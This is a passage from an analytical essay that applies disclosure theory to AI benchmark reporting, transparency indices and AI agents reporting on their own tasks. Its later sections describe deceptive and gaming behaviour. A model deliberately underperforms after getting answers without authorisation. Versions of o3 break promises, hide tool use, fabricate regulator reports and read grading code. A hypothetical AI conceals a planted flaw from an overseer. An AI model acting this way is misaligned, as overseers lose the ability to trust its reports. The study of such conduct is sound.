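Carroll and Egorov assume that the receiver can choose among equilibria, so their result shows when one check makes full disclosure possible, but not when full disclosure is the only outcome.

### Requiring every attribute

A law can require the sender to report each attribute separately. Where full disclosure is already an equilibrium, the law imposes it in place of one with pooling. This usually hurts the sender but does not always help the receiver. The first row below gives the sender's chance of acceptance, and the others give its profit per potential buyer.

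| Example | Sender, before and after a mandate | Receiver, before and after a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| (4,0) or (0,4), alternative worth 1.5 | 1.00, 0.50 | 2.00, 2.75 |
| Sun: quality 1, located at 0 or 1 | 0.50, 0.25 | 0, 0.125 |
| Celik and Drugov: (0.6,0.4) or (0.4,0.6) | 0.272, 0.267 | 0.137, 0.144 |
| Celik and Drugov: (1,0) or (0,1) | 0.272, 0.250 | 0.137, 0.125 |

In the last row, a mandate hurts both sides, because the seller responds by raising its price. Celik and Drugov find that when weights and qualities are both uniformly distributed, the total gain to seller and buyers is higher on average if the seller reveals only its average score. They also cite a 2014 model by Ma and Mak in which buyers do better when a public agency publishes an average of the quality attributes than when it publishes each one.

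Competition affects who loses from a disclosure mandate. In Hotz and Xiao's example with full sorting, a mandate would lower both firms' profits by making them compete harder on price. A mandate would add no information where rivals already disclose everything, as in the main result of Dearden and colleagues.

Mandates can also affect attributes that they don't cover. Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2013), in *The Real Costs of Disclosure*, model a manager who can report some information but not the rest. Greater disclosure leads the manager to improve what the firm can report at the expense of what it can't. In *Disclosure to an Audience with Limited Attention*, observers have to divide their attention, so disclosure in one area can crowd out disclosure in an unrelated one, and requiring more disclosure can make observers' beliefs less accurate.

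A rule about who must hear a disclosure can have the opposite effect from a rule about what the sender must disclose. Bond and Zeng find that firms disclose less when any disclosure must be entirely public. The US has had such a rule, Regulation Fair Disclosure, since October 2000. As Duke University's *Selective Private Disclosure* (2023) explains, a firm that privately reveals material information must promptly release it to the whole market. The rule still allows a firm to tell no one.

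In the four-type example, if one audience cares only about the first attribute and the other only about the second, private disclosure lets each learn the score it cares about. If the sender must tell both audiences the same thing, A, B and C can again stay silent. UCLA Anderson Review describes a separate model, by Michaeli, in which forcing equal access makes disclosure fairer but reduces the total amount of information.

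## Whether tests of AI systems reduce to one ranking

AI developers report scores on many benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as coding and mathematics or of safety properties such as refusing harmful requests. Here the developer is the sender, its system's list of scores is the type, and the receivers are customers, regulators and anyone else who evaluates the system. If one underlying factor explained nearly all the differences between systems, and every evaluator wanted more of it, quality would in effect have a single dimension. Evaluators would then take silence as a sign of low scores, and silence would unravel.

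### How the Epoch Capabilities Index merges tests

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one number per system, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index uses 41 benchmarks. Few systems have taken all the same tests, so a plain average would favor those that happened to take easy ones. The index instead estimates a capability *C* for each system, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *α* for each benchmark. It assumes that

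expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21.

| System's index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
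|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The difficulty of two benchmarks can be compared when some of the same systems have taken both. If those systems score 90 percent on one and 30 percent on the other, the second is harder, so a score of 60 percent on the second implies that a new system is more capable than the same score on the first would. All the capabilities, difficulties and slopes are estimated together. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

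### How much of capability one factor explains

The index assumes that one number can sum up a system's abilities, so it can't by itself show that this is true. But one can check how well that number predicts a system's scores on individual benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² was 0.81, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. This somewhat overstates how well the method predicts new scores, because it was fitted to the same scores it was tested on.

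The prediction errors also differed by company. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two companies train for different strengths.

Principal component analysis allows for more than one factor. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between systems, then a second that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance. Its main weights are all positive and similar in size, so it measures general capability. The second component gives positive weights to tests of long practical tasks, such as operating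 a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring systems on this second component are all Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI.

Half the variance is a lot for one factor, but the one-dimensional argument works only if one factor explains nearly all of it. It is unclear how much the other half matters. When Epoch AI compared the components with those from random data, the second was of borderline significance and the rest looked like noise. Even so, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that the advantage in software persisted in recent models, although for two of them the gap between mathematics and the general index had shrunk to a point or less.

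The results also depend on which systems one compares. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed rankings. But some of these benchmarks cover systems released years apart, and a system from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 at almost everything. If a general factor has a variance of 9 across all systems and an unrelated specialty has a variance of 1, the general factor explains 90 percent of the variation. Among systems released in the same few months, the general factor's variance might be only 1, and it would then explain half. Customers mostly choose among contemporaries, so correlations across many years overstate how useful a single ranking would be to them.

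The number of factors also depends on the tests and test takers. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one 2023 study found three factors and another found only one. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) finds that four skills predict scores much better than one, but its test takers include groups of humans. Most humans find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions hard, while many AI systems show the opposite pattern, so some of the improvement may come from comparing people with machines. Only 6 percent of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs settled on the same four skills only after the researchers added assumptions about which test takers should do better.

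Other evidence suggests that different capability tests measure much the same thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 systems on 56 benchmarks. Tests of reasoning correlated with tests of knowledge about as strongly as they did with each other. Of the capabilities studied, only summarization was distinct from the rest.

### Which safety tests tracked capability

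If safety also rose with general capability, one ranking might cover both. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*. They gave each of 26 chat systems a capability score, the first principal component of its results on capability benchmarks, and correlated it with results on safety benchmarks, which were scored so that a higher result always meant safer.

| Safety property | Benchmark | Rank correlation with capability |
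|---|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −0.31 |
| Avoiding bias in ambiguous questions | BBQ | −0.37 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking hazardous knowledge of biology | WMDP | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks largely measured capability. A developer could raise those scores just by building a more capable system and then present the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. More capable systems did slightly worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a system's refusals, and much worse on the biology questions, where a wrong answer counts as safe.

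The result sometimes depended on how researchers measured a property. Calibration, for example, is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. One measure of it, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, but another, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of 0.20.

### Newer results on safety

The clearest trade-off in the 2026 studies is between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, compared 134 systems on eight safety benchmarks. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests, and their results correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering requests that only look harmful, and its correlations with the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77. Desai and colleagues also found a strong inverse relation between the two goals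 in a different set of systems.

In the eight-benchmark study, one factor explains 47 percent of the variance, two explain 69 percent and three explain 77 percent. The 47 percent is close to Epoch AI's figure for capability, but here the second factor adds much more than noise would. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though they say they can't clearly decide between two factors and three. Truthfulness has almost no correlation with refusal strictness, so one can predict little about whether a system tells the truth from how readily it refuses.

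Desai and colleagues found that even benchmarks with the same safety label often rank AI systems differently, much as ESG raters scored the same category differently. The scoring method may be part of the reason, since benchmarks that use an AI system to grade free-form answers tended to correlate with each other even when they claimed to measure different things. They also found that tests of privacy and unsafe behavior were strongly negatively correlated with capability.

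All these tests use single prompts. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. One benchmark they used, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes when told to do it. Another, InjecAgent, tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. Among 18 systems from 2024 and 2025, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, with a safety score of 0.89 out of 1, but scored only 0.32 on InjecAgent. GPT-4.1-nano was the safest on InjecAgent, with 0.94, but scored 0.42 on AgentHarm. This reversal may partly reflect low capability, because a small system that tries a harmful task and fails looks safe on AgentHarm.

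Wang and colleagues also show how easily a trade-off can appear by chance. Among their first seven systems, those better at recognizing harmless behavior seemed less safe on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 systems, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The evidence for a trade-off between refusing and answering comes from much larger samples.

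Some safety properties go together. Systems that were safer on AgentHarm also resisted jailbreaks better, with a correlation of 0.72 after Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge. Systems with more general knowledge did better on customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). None of the three 2026 studies treats reward hacking, in which a system games the scoring of its task, as a separate attribute, so they can't show whether it follows any of these patterns.

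### A pair that no single ranking orders

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched together in 2026, show how capability and safeguards can conflict. Both have the same base model (The Decoder, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*). Fable 5 has conservative safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 lacks some of them, in areas such as cybersecurity, and is available only to selected partners. R&D World (2026) gives these scores, taken from Anthropic's own report on the two systems.

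| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0 | 84.3 |

Mythos 5 is at least as good on all three, so an evaluator who cares only about capability will prefer it, while one who worries about misuse by the public will prefer Fable 5. The safeguards also hinder people with harmless aims. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside organizations tested Fable 5, it refused some of their prompts or passed them to an older and weaker system, Claude Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, this happened every time.

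On capability alone, clear reversals are harder to find. Claude Opus 4.8 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 69.2 to 58.6 on SWE-bench Pro, while GPT-5.5 led 83.4 to 82.7 on Terminal-Bench. But the second gap is only 0.7 points, and GPT-5.5 ran with OpenAI's own Codex software, so the setup may account for its lead.

### Why correlation is not enough

Even if one factor explained all the test results, evaluators might not agree on a ranking, because some might want more of the factor and others less. The refusal results come close to this case, with tests of harmful and harmless requests at opposite ends of one statistical factor, strictness. An evaluator who mainly fears misuse prefers strict systems, while one who mainly wants a useful assistant prefers permissive ones. Cash-flow variance in Bond and Zeng's example is also a single number that some investors like and others dislike, and firms with very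 high or very low variance stay silent.

Knowledge of biology raises the same problem. In the *Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, the hazardous biology and chemistry questions from WMDP depend on the same skill as graduate-level science questions and hard mathematics. A drug company may want a system that scores high on all of them, while a biosecurity official may see the same scores as a danger. The same goes for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench and 98 percent on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark, but someone defending a computer network might count the ExploitBench score against the system.

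A small second factor can also dominate an evaluator's valuations if he weighs it heavily. In the earlier illustration, the general factor had a variance of 9 and the specialty a variance of 1. If an evaluator gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the general factor contributes 0.1² × 9 = 0.09 to the variance of his valuations, and the specialty contributes 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. The specialty then accounts for 90 percent of the variance in his valuations but only 10 percent of the variance in scores.

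A factor analysis also can't find differences that its benchmarks don't measure. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, almost none of the benchmarks behind the general index cover cybersecurity, and Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate cybersecurity index. An evaluator who cares mainly about hacking would learn little from a finding that one factor explains most of the variation in scores on the general index's benchmarks.

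Whether a small specialty makes silence attractive also depends on how the evaluator decides. Suppose one system scores 11 on software and 9 on mathematics, another scores 9 and 11, and the two are equally common. An evaluator cares about only one subject, which is equally likely to be either, and approves any system he expects to score at least 9.5 on it. A developer that proves its scores wins approval half the time. If both developers stay silent, he expects a score of 10 on either subject and always approves. If the threshold were 8.5, he would approve both systems even after seeing their scores, so the developers would gain nothing from silence.

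At the threshold of 9.5, the general factor still limits which developers can stay silent and be approved. The evaluator approves silent developers only if those whose systems score 8 on both subjects make up no more than a quarter of the pool. But when two systems have similar general capability, a small difference in specialty can be enough to keep both developers silent.

### Where a common worst type exists

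If evaluators all agree on which type is worst, each can be skeptical of nondisclosure without knowing how the others weight the attributes. Whether they share a worst type depends on what the attributes are.

| Attributes | Is one type worst for every evaluator? |
|---|---|
| Coding, mathematics and other skills that evaluators want | Yes, a system that is weak at all of them |
| Truthfulness and refusing harmful requests | Yes, a system that does badly at both |
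| Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | Yes, if some systems do badly at both |
| Strictness, as a single attribute | No, some evaluators fear strict systems and others permissive ones |
| Knowledge of biology or hacking | No, it is useful to some evaluators and dangerous to others |

Strong correlations among useful skills make it more likely that some system is worst on every measure, because systems that are weak at one skill are usually weak at the others too. The trade-off between refusing and answering makes such a system less likely. If scores on the two follow a bell curve with a correlation of −0.7, about one system in eight is in the bottom half on both, compared with one in four if the scores were unrelated. Systems among the very worst on both would be much rarer still. An evaluator can reasonably suspect that a silent developer's system is mediocre on both,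 but has less reason to suspect that it is terrible on both.

As with the durable and fast products, what evaluators should suspect about a silent developer's system depends on whom the developer expects to face. If the evaluators all share one suspicion, it should be that the system has little biological knowledge when the developer mainly expects drug companies, and a lot when it mainly expects biosecurity officials.

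A developer that proves its system's general capability may not be able to hide much about the system's hazardous knowledge. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −0.88, which means that a system's rank on capability accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in ranks on the biology questions. Capability rank predicts much less about what the system will do with that knowledge, because systems with the same base model can have different safeguards, as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 do.

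## Whether reports on AI systems meet the conditions for silence

When evaluators disagree about an attribute such as knowledge of biology, a developer may have reason to leave it out of its reports. The theory of silence as insurance applies to that developer only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
| The sender doesn't know the evaluator's weights | The types fall into one order, and the best silent type usually discloses |
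| The sender's payoff is concave or depends on a threshold | Silence earns no more on average than proof |
| The sender can prove true claims and can't make false ones | Evaluators have little reason to believe a report |
| The evaluator knows that the sender has a result to withhold | Silence may mean that there is no result |

Senders can instead stay silent because the evaluator doesn't know whether a result exists, which is the obstacle Dye identified. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) also credits a 1988 paper by Jung and Kwon. In the example with five equally likely qualities, the value of silence depends on how sure the evaluator is that the sender has a result.

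| Chance that the sender has a result | Price of silence | Qualities that stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.71 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.57 | 1 and 2 |
| 10% | 2.94 | 1 and 2 |

When 90 percent of senders have a result, for example, the silent senders are the 10 percent with no result, whose average quality is 3, and the 18 percent with a result of 1. The evaluator's weights are known here and the payoff is linear, so senders don't stay silent for insurance. Those with bad results stay silent because the evaluator can't tell them apart from those with no result. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* points out that senders without evidence can't prove they have none.

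The two explanations predict different omissions. A sender that wants insurance withholds results that would please some evaluators and displease others, while a sender that hides among senders that have no evidence withholds results that would displease every evaluator.

### What developers leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of information about their flagship models as of May 2025. A developer earned one point for each kind it disclosed in enough detail. Some of the results on testing and safeguards follow.

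| Information | Developers that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Which risks the developer considered | 9 |
| Which safeguards it added after initial training | 8 |
| Which outside parties it hired to test for risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| How well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
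| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| How far the training data overlap with the tests | 0 |

Good capability results help to sell a system, but Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risk results could increase a developer's liability and the chance of lawsuits. These are costs of disclosure, and as in the five-quality example, high enough costs can keep a developer silent even if it knows exactly what its evaluators want.

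Publishing strong capability results and no risk results also looks unlike insurance. In the four-type example, A and B are protected because they hide both scores. A developer that shows only capability is acting more like the laboratory players with a 1 and a 5, most of whom showed only the 5. Insurance could still explain omissions among the risk results, for instance on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but the index doesn't divide risk results that finely.

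Developers also tend to leave out the same things. Of the 100 indicators, Anthropic disclosed all but two of those that OpenAI did, plus others, and DeepSeek disclosed all but three of those that Alibaba did. If each developer hid only the results on which its own system was weak, the gaps would probably differ more. Shared gaps are consistent with a cost that all developers face, such as the risk of litigation. They are also consistent with a pool in which every developer hides the same attributes, so they don't rule out insurance.

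The index records whether a developer disclosed a result, not what the result was. A developer that never tested for a risk gets the same zero as one that ran the test and hid a bad outcome. So for many of the gaps, readers don't know whether a withheld result exists.

Developers sometimes publish bad news about their own models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, the company's own report on the model, describes how the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the case as evidence that models reason about how graders will judge them. A customer might think less of the model because of this behavior, but a regulator might give Anthropic credit for disclosing it.

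### Whether developers know the weights

The weights in the transparency index are public, and every item counts for one point. Developers earn points for disclosing information, whatever it shows, so a developer that cared only about its score would disclose everything. IBM came close, with 95 points. But the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, although stricter indicators may account for part of the drop. Most developers evidently care more about other audiences or the drawbacks of disclosure than about the index.

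Wan and colleagues scored six companies that had not submitted reports, using whatever those companies had made public. This is close to counting blanks as zeros. But ten of the 23 companies they contacted, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, didn't take part and received no score. One company said its team was too busy.

Developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, more than double the average of those that sell to both businesses and consumers. The theory suggests this may be because a developer with a narrower audience knows better what that audience wants and has less use for insurance. Wan and colleagues give a simpler explanation, which is that businesses building products on a model take on its risks and so have more use for the information. Only four developers sell mainly to businesses, and one of them scored 39, so the data can't separate these explanations.

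The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is closer to a case of unknown weights. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and each expert could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so a company can't work out any one expert's weights even afterwards. But the company receives the average of the experts' grades, and averaging removes much of the risk that would make silence attractive, as it does when there are many buyers.

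The institute also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, and the replies look like ordinary unraveling. The five companies that answered have the five highest overall scores, from Anthropic's 2.66 down to Z.ai's 0.88, on a scale where an A is worth 4. The four that didn't answer scored between 0.33 and 0.87. If replies had nothing to do with scores, the chance of this pattern would be 1 in 126.

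A company's expected grade could affect whether it answers the survey, but answering could also raise its grade, because it is one of the 37 indicators and gives the experts more to credit. xAI replied in earlier editions but not in this one, and its rank fell from fourth to seventh. It may have stayed silent because it expected a poor grade, or received a poor grade because it stayed silent. Mixed strengths don't explain who replied either, since Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received identical grades in five of the six areas and only Z.ai answered.

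Governments may tell some developers more than others about how much weight they give each dimension of quality. Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the administration had reviewed its framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies but would not publish it. Those companies presumably learned something about how the government will judge their systems. Other companies must guess, and outside readers can't tell whether a report covers what the government asked for.

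### Thresholds and proof

Some decisions about AI systems are yes or no. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026, citing national security. An official with that power is a single decisive receiver, and a developer facing one has a payoff with a threshold. Each customer who chooses whether to subscribe at a fixed price also creates a threshold.

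Silence helps a developer only if evaluators would accept a typical undisclosed system. It would be a poor strategy with an official who blocks any system he knows little about. Neither index measures how developers value approval or how much they dislike risk, so the claim that developers meet the condition on payoffs is an inference from the decisions they face.

Outsiders can check only some of what developers publish. Twelve of the 13 developers in the transparency index published capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. Only IBM did so for risk tests. None reported adequately on whether its model had trained on material from the tests, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization. The Future of Life Institute says that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official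 reports are truthful.

These gaps weaken the case for applying the theory, which assumes that a sender can always prove its type. A skeptical reader would treat a score that can't be checked much as Grossman's buyers treat a claim without a warranty. Outsiders can verify some claims by running their own tests on a released system, but they have much less scope to check results from tests the developer ran before adding safeguards.

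### Scores that readers don't know are missing

Chatbot Arena ranks AI systems by asking users to choose between answers from two anonymous systems. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, while academic laboratories tested none.

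Choosing the best of several scores inflates the published result, because each score is partly luck. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a system, the copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four systems ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger system scored 1097 and 1059, with nine systems between them.

The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 20 points either way. If this corresponds to a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores would be about 20 points above the copies' true level on average, and the highest of ten would be about 15 points above it.

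A reader who thinks a developer tested only one copy, when it tested 27, will take the score at face value instead of subtracting the 20 points. In the model by Hoffmann and colleagues, a wary receiver gains from selective disclosure because he knows how many attributes the sender can choose from. Arena readers didn't know that developers could withhold scores, let alone how many they had withheld.

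Readers didn't know that the other scores existed, which is enough to explain this silence without unknown weights. Each version had a single overall score, and every developer wanted it to be high. Several of the researchers have an interest in the leaderboard's rules because they work for Cohere, whose systems compete on it. They recommend that the Arena publish every score, including those from private tests. Readers would then know about each result, which was the missing condition.

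### What the law requires developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used for training. They must also keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to regulators on request. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to information about its capabilities and limits. The law exempts some open models from the documentation duties. If a model poses what the law calls systemic risk, its developer must also test for and reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the authorities.

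Members of the public therefore have a legal right to the training summary but not to most test results. The summary does cover training data, about which developers have been especially secretive. In the transparency index, they disclosed on average only 15 percent of the information about the properties of that data. Wan and colleagues attribute some of the secrecy about training to copyright lawsuits.

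California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires more public reporting about extreme risks. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of how they assessed those risks, what they found, and how much outside evaluators were involved. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the larger ones must also send it summaries of the risks from using models internally.

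SB 53 strengthens two of the conditions. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which brings reports closer to the verifiable messages in the theory. It lets developers redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy and security allow, so readers can tell that something is missing. The law doesn't require developers to report everyday attributes, such as how often a system refuses harmless requests, and it doesn't cover powerful models trained with less computing power than its threshold.

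Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favor private disclosure. As in Bond and Zeng's model, developers who can disclose privately have less need for silence as insurance, so regulators may learn more under such rules while the public learns no more than before. The public may even assume that a test missing from a published report was never run, when a regulator has already seen the result.

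### AI systems that report on their own work

An AI system is itself a sender when it reports on a task it has carried out. Its type is what it did and what it found. The receiver is an overseer, which may be a person or, as often happens in training, an automated grader.

Højmark and colleagues studied whether training makes systems more responsive to what they believe a grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

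Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. To complete the task, they had to break the promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended far more on what it believed about the grader. In the documents, the grader and the company's leaders wanted different things, because a system that learns only what the grader wants may infer that everyone wants the same. In earlier trials, that inference had made it impossible to tell whom the system was trying to please.

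A similar pattern appeared with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users, company leaders and an invented EU law. When the conflict was between two of those other parties, their choices changed relatively little. The increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others, and the systems didn't always recall the invented documents. Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run without safety training, so their figures don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

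The experiment suggests that an overseer's weights may not stay unknown. A system that acts on beliefs about its grader has a reason to find out what the grader rewards. The o3 versions searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of samples on tests designed to reveal this tendency. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that agents had tried to learn how an evaluation scored them. However, Højmark and colleagues supplied the beliefs, so they measured how systems use them but not how accurately systems form them.

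Suppose an agent has written a program that passes every test but is insecure. If the agent doesn't know whether the overseer cares more about the tests or about security, it might report only that the program is finished. If it knows that a grader will look only at the tests, it will report that they all passed and has no reason to mention security. A person who later relies on the program then learns nothing about the flaw, even though the grader has learned about everything it rewards. This is the same narrow disclosure that a receiver may get by publishing how much weight he gives each dimension of quality.

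An agent can also be confident and wrong. The late version of o3, for example, acted on preferences that the researchers had made up. Such a system has no use for insurance either, and what it omits will depend on what it mistakenly thinks the grader ignores.

Thresholds are common in this setting because many coding tasks end with tests that a program either passes or fails. In one transcript, the late version reasoned that the grader would run such tests and mark a failure. A dislike of risk is less likely, because o3 was trained with reinforcement learning, which normally pushes a system toward the highest average reward. Both points are inferences from how training works, and the experiment didn't measure attitudes to risk.

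The condition on proof often fails, because AI systems can lie. In one run, the late version promised the supervisor that it would never use the tool, used it, and didn't admit this to the user. In a second test, a system faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Again, the late version's willingness to fabricate figures depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, and the early version's only slightly. An agent's report therefore counts as proof only where the overseer can check it against files, logs or test results. Elsewhere the overseer has to decide which claims to check, as in the models by Glazer and Rubinstein and by Carroll and Egorov.

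Logs also determine whether the overseer knows that something is missing. A complete record of the agent's work would show that it ran a test and left the result out, which an overseer who reads only the final report can't see. In the Claude Mythos case, the worse solution alone didn't show that the model could have submitted a better one.

An agent that runs an experiment 20 times and reports only the best result would create the same problem as a developer that tests many versions on the Arena. If the runs differ only by chance, the best of 20 is on average almost 1.9 standard deviations above the true value. An overseer who doesn't know about the other 19 runs can't correct for this.

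Applying the disclosure theory to AI systems is still an analogy, because Højmark and colleagues measured broken promises and false reports, while the theory concerns true reports that leave something out. A closer test would give a system several true findings about its own work and vary what it is told about the weight the overseer gives each one. If the system omitted findings as insurance, it would omit more when it was told less about the weights, and it would mostly omit findings on which overseers disagree.

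### Whether an AI system's payoff depends on the truth

An overseer may try to deter omissions by assuming the worst about whatever a system leaves out of its report. Whether this can work depends on the system's objective. If its payoff depends only on the grader's verdict, and not on its type, full disclosure is an equilibrium as long as the system can prove what it did.

The late version of o3 seems closer to this case than the early one, since its conduct depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. But that is an inference from a few tasks, and a system might aim only to satisfy the grader when it writes code but have other aims when it gives advice.

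Disclosure can fail when systems with different things to hide want to be mistaken for each other. A payoff that depends on the truth need not prevent disclosure. For example, a system that also values giving the overseer an accurate picture has one more reason to disclose.

Suppose an AI system has put a flaw in one of two files, and the overseer can inspect only one of them. The system gets a payoff of 1 if the flaw survives and 0 if the overseer finds it, so it benefits when the overseer suspects the wrong file. If it proves where the flaw is, the overseer inspects that file and the system gets 0.

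However the overseer interprets silence, he can't deter both types from it. If he responds by inspecting the first file, a system with a flaw in the second gets 1. If he tosses a coin to choose the file, both types get ½ on average. However he divides his inspections, at least one type gets ½ or more by staying silent, so full disclosure is not an equilibrium. The theory's prediction comes from the conflict between the two types and would be the same if the overseer's weights were public.

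The overseer can change this if he is willing to reject the whole program whenever the system doesn't show where the flaw is. Silence then gives the system a payoff of 0, the same as proof, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. He will be willing only if losing the program is no worse for him than an even chance of leaving the flaw in place. Rejecting the program plays the same role here as keeping the status quo did for a committee with a biased adviser.

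An overseer can't tell which of these cases they face by testing how closely a system follows its grader. Højmark and colleagues note that some systems might value a high score for its own sake, while others might pursue it to protect a different goal, for example by avoiding being modified. Both kinds of system would behave alike while a grader was watching.
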